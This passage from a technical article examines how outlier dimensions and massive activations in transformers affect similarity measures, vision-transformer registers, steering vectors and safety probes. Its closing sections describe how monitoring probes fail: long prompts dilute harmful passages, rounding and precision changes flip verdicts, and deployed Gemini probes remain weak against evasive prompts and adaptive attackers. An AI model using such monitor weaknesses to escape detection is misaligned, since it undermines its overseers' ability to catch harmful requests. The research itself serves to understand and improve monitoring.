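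Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, measured how much each dimension contributes to the similarity between token representations in BERT, RoBERTa, GPT-2 and XLNet, using 500,000 random pairs of tokens from Wikipedia. In a late layer of XLNet, the average similarity was 0.98, and one of the 768 dimensions contributed more than 99% of it.

A dimension with the same value at every token would raise all similarities by a similar amount and might not change how pairs of tokens rank. To check whether the largest dimension did more than this, Timkey and van Schijndel removed it and compared the new similarities with the old ones. The new values explained only 3% of the variation in the old ones in the last layer of XLNet and 5% in a late layer of BERT, so one dimension had almost entirely determined which tokens counted as similar in those layers.

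These dimensions mattered much less to the models' own predictions. Setting them to zero in the last layers of XLNet and GPT-2 barely changed the predictions, though the mismatch was smaller in BERT. Their values depended strongly on whether a token was a full stop or came first in the text. Other outlier dimensions can track a subject or word frequency, so high variance alone doesn't show that a dimension is meaningless.

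Timkey and van Schijndel subtracted each dimension's mean and divided by its standard deviation, so that every dimension varied by the same amount. After this simple correction, similarities between words agreed better with human judgements in nearly all layers. Earlier researchers had concluded that the last layers lose information about word meaning, but after the correction these layers did about as well as the middle ones, or better. The last layers still contained the information, which a few dimensions had obscured when similarity was measured.

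### Attention maps and register tokens

Outliers cause a visible problem in image models. A vision transformer cuts an image into patches and treats each as a token. Researchers often map the attention each patch receives, hoping to see which objects the model uses.

In *Vision Transformers Need Registers* (2023), Darcet, Oquab and colleagues found bright spots on attention maps where the image contained only plain background. In the largest version of the image model DINOv2, the spots came from about 2% of patches, whose output vectors were roughly ten times as long as the others. These vectors had lost much of the information about their own part of the image. A simple classifier could identify a patch's position from its vector 42% of the time for ordinary patches, but only 23% for outlier patches.

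Outlier patches contained information about the whole image, and Darcet and colleagues proposed that the model reuses uninformative patches as temporary storage. They trained new models with registers (extra blank tokens) added to the input. The long patch vectors disappeared and the attention maps became much cleaner. On one set of photographs, the score of a method that finds objects from the model's features rose from 35.3 to 55.4 with DINOv2 and from 11.7 to 27.1 with DeiT-III. But with OpenCLIP, a model trained on images and captions, the score fell slightly, from 38.8 to 37.1.

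The storage explanation remains uncertain because accuracy didn't fall when Mingjie Sun and colleagues replaced registers with their averages. A register can therefore contain information about an image that the model doesn't need for classification.

Registers also work without retraining. Jiang, Dravid and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers*, traced the outliers in OpenCLIP to fewer than ten feed-forward neurons in one layer. They added a blank token to the trained model. For a small set of such neurons, they copied each neuron's highest activation to the blank token and set the neuron to zero at every other token. This moved the outliers out of the image and produced attention maps about as clean as those of models trained with registers. DINOv2's classification accuracy stayed at 86.3%.

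When Jiang and colleagues set the neurons to zero everywhere instead, OpenCLIP's accuracy fell by about 20%. The model depended on the large values, but they didn't have to be at any particular patch. *ViT-5* (2026) includes four registers by default and has clearer attention maps, though its developers attribute this to both the registers and a new position encoding.

Registers help less with SAEs than these maps suggest. In a small DINOv2 model, Delisle and Tan found that PC1 held 96% of the variance among patches without registers and 4% with them. The gap between the two error scores almost vanished, but only because the total error rose to match the error outside PC1:

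| DINOv2 activations | PC1's share | Unexplained, total | Unexplained, outside PC1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No registers | 96% | 1.3% | 34.3% |
| Registers added to the finished model | 4% | 41.5% | 42.9% |
| Registers included in training | 4% | 42.8% | 44.1% |

Registers made the usual score less misleading, but the last column gives no evidence that cleaner attention maps make the remaining features easier for an SAE to capture. That column isn't a fair ranking of the three, because registers also change the activations that the SAE has to reconstruct.

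### Spreading outliers across the axes may not help

Some optimizers reduce kurtosis by spreading a large value over many dimensions. This probably wouldn't fix PC1 dominance, although the experiments so far haven't tested it directly. If one direction holds 97% of the variance, rotating the activations changes that direction's coordinates but not its share of the variance. The ratio $\gamma$ also stays the same, because it depends only on the length of the mean and the total variance. It therefore predicts the same number of dead features for a mean of 1,000 in one dimension as for a mean of 316 in each of ten.

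Spreading could even make the problem harder to notice. After a rotation, no single dimension stands out, and dividing each dimension by its standard deviation no longer removes the dominant direction, though removing PC1 still would. Park and colleagues' outlier-free model, for example, kept its attention sinks, and we can't tell from its near-zero excess kurtosis how much variance PC1 held.

By the same reasoning, methods that shorten the sink's vector, such as gates on attention heads, should help more than methods that only rotate it. Results from Pythia-1.4B support this indirectly. In the middle layer, PC1 accounted for 93% of the variance, and only 8% of the top 50 features recurred in a second run. In the last layer, PC1 accounted for 11% of the variance, and 96% of the top features recurred without any repair.

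## Do outliers make a model harder to steer or monitor?

Researchers can steer a model by adding a vector to its activations, and monitor it with probes, small classifiers that read those activations. Both methods can go wrong when a few dimensions have much larger values than the rest. In the clearest experiment, probes on a model with massive activations did worse than random guessing until the researchers rescaled each dimension. Researchers have little evidence that outliers cause the main failures of steering vectors or deployed probes, but they have rarely tested this directly.

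### How one dimension can dominate a steering vector

The most common steering vector is a difference in means. Researchers run the model on two sets of prompts, one with the behaviour they want and one without it. They subtract the average activations at some layer and add the result during later runs:

$$v=\mu_+-\mu_-,\qquad h\leftarrow h+\alpha v.$$

Here $\mu_+$ and $\mu_-$ are the two averages, $h$ is a token's activation vector and $\alpha$ is the steering strength.

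Suppose one dimension has a value near 3,000 and is 1% higher on the first set of prompts, while 100 other dimensions carry the behaviour and are each higher by 1. The outlier adds $30^2=900$ to the steering vector's squared length, and the other dimensions together add 100. The outlier therefore accounts for 90% of the squared length, even if its shift has nothing to do with the behaviour.

If researchers scale this vector to a length of 10, it moves the outlier by 9.5 and each meaningful dimension by only 0.32. The unscaled vector moves each meaningful dimension by the intended 1, but it also moves the outlier by 30. That may do little harm, since 30 is 1% of the outlier's value. In this example, the outlier mainly makes the vector's length a poor guide to how strongly it steers the model.

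A shift of this size can arise by chance. The largest massive activation in LLaMA2-7B has a standard deviation of 141 across texts, so its averages over two sets of 20 texts would typically differ by about 45.

Many researchers use the last token of the prompt, which often avoids this problem because massive activations usually occur at the first token. If all prompts begin with the same marker, that marker's vector is identical in both sets, so the subtraction cancels it.

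Averaging over all the tokens in a prompt can bring the problem back. If a dimension is 3,000 at the first token and zero elsewhere, its average is 60 in a 50-token prompt and 50 in a 60-token prompt. A steering vector computed by subtracting one average from the other would then have a 10 in that dimension only because the prompts differ in length. Using only the last token doesn't exclude ordinary outlier dimensions, which can be large there too.

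Pham, Abdullaev and colleagues (2026), in *High-Dimensional Random Projection for Activation Steering in Language Models*, note that the difference in means is the best linear direction for separating the two sets when activations within each set vary equally in all directions. Outlier dimensions usually violate this condition. The best direction in general is

$$w\propto S^{-1}v,$$

where $S$ is the covariance within the sets. Suppose the outlier in the example has a standard deviation of 150, the 100 meaningful dimensions have standard deviations of 1, and all of them vary independently. Along $v$, the averages of the two sets are only 0.22 standard deviations apart. Along $w$, they are 10 apart.

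This matters most when researchers also use $v$ as a probe. The direction that best separates two sets of prompts isn't necessarily the best one for steering the model's behaviour.

### Vector length and the first token

In *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition*, Aparin and Gaintseva (2026) tested whether a concept is stored in the direction of a token's vector or in its length. For each of seven models with 1 to 70 billion parameters, they trained one probe on the raw vectors, one on the same vectors scaled to length 1, and one on the lengths alone. The table shows each probe's accuracy for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

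| Dataset | Raw vector | Scaled to length 1 | Length only |
|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA (truthfulness) | 81.6% | 81.1% | 53.8% |
| SST-2 (sentiment) | 92.5% | 92.4% | 53.4% |
| CivilComments (toxicity) | 84.0% | 83.9% | 53.1% |
| IMDB (sentiment) | 88.5% | 88.4% | 47.9% |

Removing the length barely affected accuracy, and using the length alone was little better than guessing. The other models gave similar results, so these concepts are stored almost entirely in the vector's direction. The experiment doesn't show whether outlier dimensions matter, because scaling a vector to length 1 divides every entry by the same number. An outlier with 90% of the squared length still has 90% afterwards.

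The study also shows that sink tokens can distort statistics on vector length. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the standard deviation of vector length was 7.2% of the mean at the last prompt token and 11.0% at generated tokens. Across all prompt tokens, it was 478.8%, because vector lengths differed greatly between positions, especially between the first token and the rest.

If one token in a hundred has a vector 100 times as long as the others, the mean length is about twice the typical length, and the standard deviation is about 495% of the mean. A researcher who set the steering strength as a fraction of the mean length would steer ordinary tokens about twice as hard as intended.

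The vector's length also affected how well the models wrote after steering. Aparin and Gaintseva rotated each token's vector until it had a cosine similarity of 0.7 with the concept's direction. Making the rotated vector 20% longer, rather than keeping its original length, reduced perplexity by a factor of about 1.8 and changed scores on the target behaviour by no more than about 2.5 percentage points.

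They also compared two steering methods that preserve the length of each token's vector. One adds the same steering vector to every token's vector and then restores the original length, while the other rotates every token's vector by the same angle. At high strengths, rotation raised perplexity much more, and sinks might also explain this result.

If an ordinary token's vector has length 60 and the sink's has length 3,000, adding a perpendicular vector of length 60 turns the ordinary token by 45 degrees but the sink by only about 1 degree. Turning every token by 45 degrees, including the sink, could disrupt the fixed key that attention heads use. Aparin and Gaintseva attribute the difference more generally to how the methods distribute the turn among tokens. Repeating the comparison with the first token left unsteered would show how much of the difference comes from the sink.

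### Why steering vectors are unreliable

A steering vector can work on average and still have the wrong effect on many inputs. *The Sharp Directions Are Against You* (Azizi, Fayyazi and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work that found the wrong effect on 30% to 50% of inputs. The paper examines one possible cause, how sharply the loss curves as the steering vector changes. In a sharply curved direction, a small change to the vector can have a large effect, which may differ from one input to the next.

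They estimated the 15 most sharply curved directions $e_i$, each of length 1, and removed them from the steering vector:

$$v_{\text{cleaned}}=v-\sum_{i=1}^{15}(e_i\cdot v)\,e_i.$$

These directions accounted for only 1% to 5% of the vector's squared length, yet the cleaned vector did better than the original in all 25 comparisons of generated text, across three models and three behaviours. In one layer of Mistral-7B, cleaning the vector raised the sentiment score from 0.67 to 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1.

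Some of the improvement may come from weaker steering. The cleaned vector changed the models' predictions less, which helps whenever the original vector pushes behaviour the wrong way. For example, in the tests of whether a model corrects a user's mistaken belief, the original vector made answers less honest, and the cleaned one reduced this effect.

The sharp directions seem to differ from the ones that outliers dominate. For sentiment in Qwen2.5-7B, Azizi and colleagues compared the sharp directions with the 15 directions along which activations vary most on Wikipedia text. The two sets overlapped about as little as randomly chosen ones. Removing the high-variance directions from the steering vector made it less effective, but removing the sharp directions did not.

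Delisle and Tan found that a single direction, dominated by massive activations, accounted for 99.9% of the variance in the middle of the base version of this model. So the high-variance directions probably include the main outliers, if the comparison included the first token. This is the most direct evidence here that outliers don't make steering unreliable, but it comes from one behaviour at one layer.

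Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, tested steering on 36 behaviours in Llama 2-7B-Chat. Steering was more reliable when the differences between individual pairs of examples pointed in similar directions, and when the two sets of activations separated well along the steering vector. Braun concludes that steering fails when a single direction can't represent the behaviour well.

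Pham and colleagues describe one way this can happen. If one set of activations takes the values −1 and 1 equally often, and the other takes −3 and 3 equally often, both average zero, so the difference in means is zero even though the sets differ. This can happen without any unusually large dimension.

Outliers could still affect Braun's two measures. Two difference vectors that share a shift of 30 in one dimension can have a cosine similarity of 0.9 even if their remaining parts, each of length 10, are perpendicular. A large, noisy dimension can also hide a good separation, as in the example with 0.22 and 10 standard deviations. Repeating the analysis after rescaling each dimension would show whether either problem occurs.

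None of these studies reports, among its main results, a comparison of steering vectors with and without their outlier dimensions. Roh and colleagues instead steered only the largest dimensions and found at most a small advantage. It is therefore unclear whether outliers contribute to unreliable steering, though the known failures have other plausible causes.

### A probe that did worse than guessing

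The evidence about probes is more direct. Kim and colleagues compared two Qwen models with a billion parameters each, one with gated attention heads and one without. On the same texts, the largest activation was 17,536 in the ungated model, at the first token in layer 8, and 378 in the gated one.

A linear probe was trained at each layer to predict the next token from the current token's vector. After one pass through the training data, the probes did much worse on the ungated model in layers 8 to 28, where it has massive activations. Their loss there was higher than that of a uniform guess, which gives every token in the vocabulary the same probability.

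Training left these probes worse than a uniform guess, which a probe with all its weights at zero would match. Their poor performance therefore doesn't show that the ungated model's activations contain little information about the next token.

When a probe is trained on activations with an outlier dimension, a learning rate that suits the ordinary dimensions can be far too high for the outlier. If a training step changes each weight by 0.001, a dimension with a value of 1 changes the probe's score for a token by 0.001. A dimension with a value of 17,536 changes it by 17.5, which multiplies that token's odds by about 40 million. If the largest value is 378, the same step multiplies the odds by less than 1.5.

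Kim and colleagues then standardized each dimension (subtracted its mean and divided by its standard deviation), as Timkey and van Schijndel had done before comparing words. Standardization makes good weights for a linear probe easier to find but doesn't change what the probe can compute. Any probe on the standardized values has an exact equivalent on the raw values, with each weight divided by that dimension's standard deviation and a different constant term.

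With the same amount of training, most of the gap between the two models disappeared. A smaller gap remained in layers 8 to 17, but only when the data included the first token. If one token in 128 has a value of 17,536 and the others are near zero, the standard deviation is about 1,540. After standardization, the first token is still about 11 standard deviations from the mean, so it can still disturb training.

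Training the probes for up to five passes through the data, at a tenth of the learning rate, closed most of the remaining gap. The ungated model therefore contained about as much linearly readable information as the gated one, but the first probes had failed to learn it. Kim and colleagues tried the longer training only on standardized activations, so we don't know whether it would also have helped the probes on raw ones.

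Gates also spread attention outputs over more directions. In a pair of Pythia models with 2.8 billion parameters, Kim and colleagues measured an effective rank of 111 without gates and 185 with them. The Qwen probes suggest that such a difference does not necessarily make the next token easier to predict from a model's activations.

Predicting the next token means choosing among a very large number of options, while a safety probe usually chooses between two, such as whether a request is harmful or not, so the experiment doesn't show how often safety probes fail in this way. But it explains why a probe's poor performance is weak evidence that a model lacks some information, unless researchers have first accounted for differences in scale.

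Scale can also affect a probe that trains successfully. Many training methods penalize the sum of the squared weights to prevent overfitting. A dimension with a value of 1,000 needs a weight of 0.001 to change the probe's score by 1, while a dimension with a value of 1 needs a weight of 1. The penalty on the second weight is a million times larger, so a probe on raw activations may favour outlier dimensions even when others are equally informative.

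### Rounding and lower precision

A deployed probe may receive activations slightly different from those it was trained on. Graphics processors add numbers in an order that can depend on the batch size (how many texts the model processes at once), and rounding makes the sum depend on that order. Companies also run models in different number formats. Khatri (2026) tested how often such changes alter a probe's classification in *Same Probe, Different Numbers*.

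The experiments covered Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and Gemma-3-4B, with three batch sizes and three number formats (one 32-bit format and two 16-bit formats, bfloat16 and float16). Khatri trained probes to detect positive film reviews and spam messages, then compared their classifications of the same texts in two runs with different settings. The table shows the share of classifications that changed.

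| Token the probe reads | All texts | Both runs generated the same tokens | Runs generated different tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last prompt token | 0.08% | 0.07% | 0.11% |
| 5th generated token | 0.87% | 0.12% | 3.75% |
| 10th generated token | 1.64% | 0.13% | 7.48% |
| 20th generated token | 2.76% | 0.15% | 12.87% |

Rounding rarely changed the probe's verdict directly. It had a much larger effect when it changed a word the model generated, because the probe was then applied to different text. Under bfloat16, changing the batch size changed the 20th token in about a quarter of cases. In the 32-bit format, changing the batch size altered none of 201,960 verdicts.

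Most of these changes didn't show up in accuracy, which differed by only 0.31 percentage points at the 20th token because newly correct verdicts nearly balanced newly wrong ones. A company that checks only accuracy could therefore miss that its monitor gives different verdicts on many cases from one run to the next.

Khatri didn't test whether outliers affect these results, but outliers could increase rounding errors. Between 2,048 and 4,096, bfloat16 can represent only multiples of 16, so the rounding error can reach 8, which is 40 times the typical activation in LLaMA2-7B. But for a dimension with a standard deviation of 141, an error of 8 is only 0.06 standard deviations. Khatri also standardized the probes' inputs, which may have prevented much of the trouble outliers could cause.

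Large activations made Gemma-3-4B fail completely when it ran in float16, a number format that can't represent values above 65,504. Activations exceeded this limit, and in the three later layers that Khatri recorded, every activation became "not a number", a code for an invalid result. The model's output scores did too. Probes can't work on such values, but the failure is easy to notice because the model can't work either. The bfloat16 format covers a far wider range and didn't have this problem.

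Khatri left the weights unquantized, so the results don't cover the 8-bit and 4-bit compression that outliers are known to disrupt. Park and colleagues' two models, each trained on a trillion tokens, would allow a direct test. Researchers could train probes on each model at 16 bits, run them on a 4-bit copy with the same prompts, and count how many classifications change. If outliers cause the changes, far more classifications should change in the Adam model than in the outlier-free one.

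### Why deployed probes fail on long prompts

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes probes built at Google DeepMind to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The main problem it reports is that probes trained on short prompts did poorly on long ones.

A probe that averages its scores over all tokens can miss a harmful passage in a long prompt because the harmless tokens outweigh it. Suppose a harmful passage of 50 tokens scores 10 per token and all other tokens score −1. The average is 4.5 for a 100-token prompt containing the passage, but −0.99 for a 50,000-token prompt containing the same passage.

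Kramár and colleagues improved detection with probes that use the highest token scores instead of an average over the whole prompt. Training on long prompts is another option, but they found it cost more than ten times as much. Google drew on their findings for the probes it now uses in Gemini. The new probes still had trouble with multi-turn conversations and prompts designed to evade detection, and they did little against attackers who adapt to them.

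These failures can all happen without massive activations, but massive activations could make averaging worse. Suppose a probe scores the first token at −100 because of its massive activations. This lowers the average by 10 in a 10-token prompt but by only 0.002 in a 50,000-token prompt. A probe trained on short prompts could learn a threshold that allows for the larger shift, and that threshold would be wrong for long prompts. Developers could check for this by comparing the probe's errors on long prompts with and without the first token included in the average.
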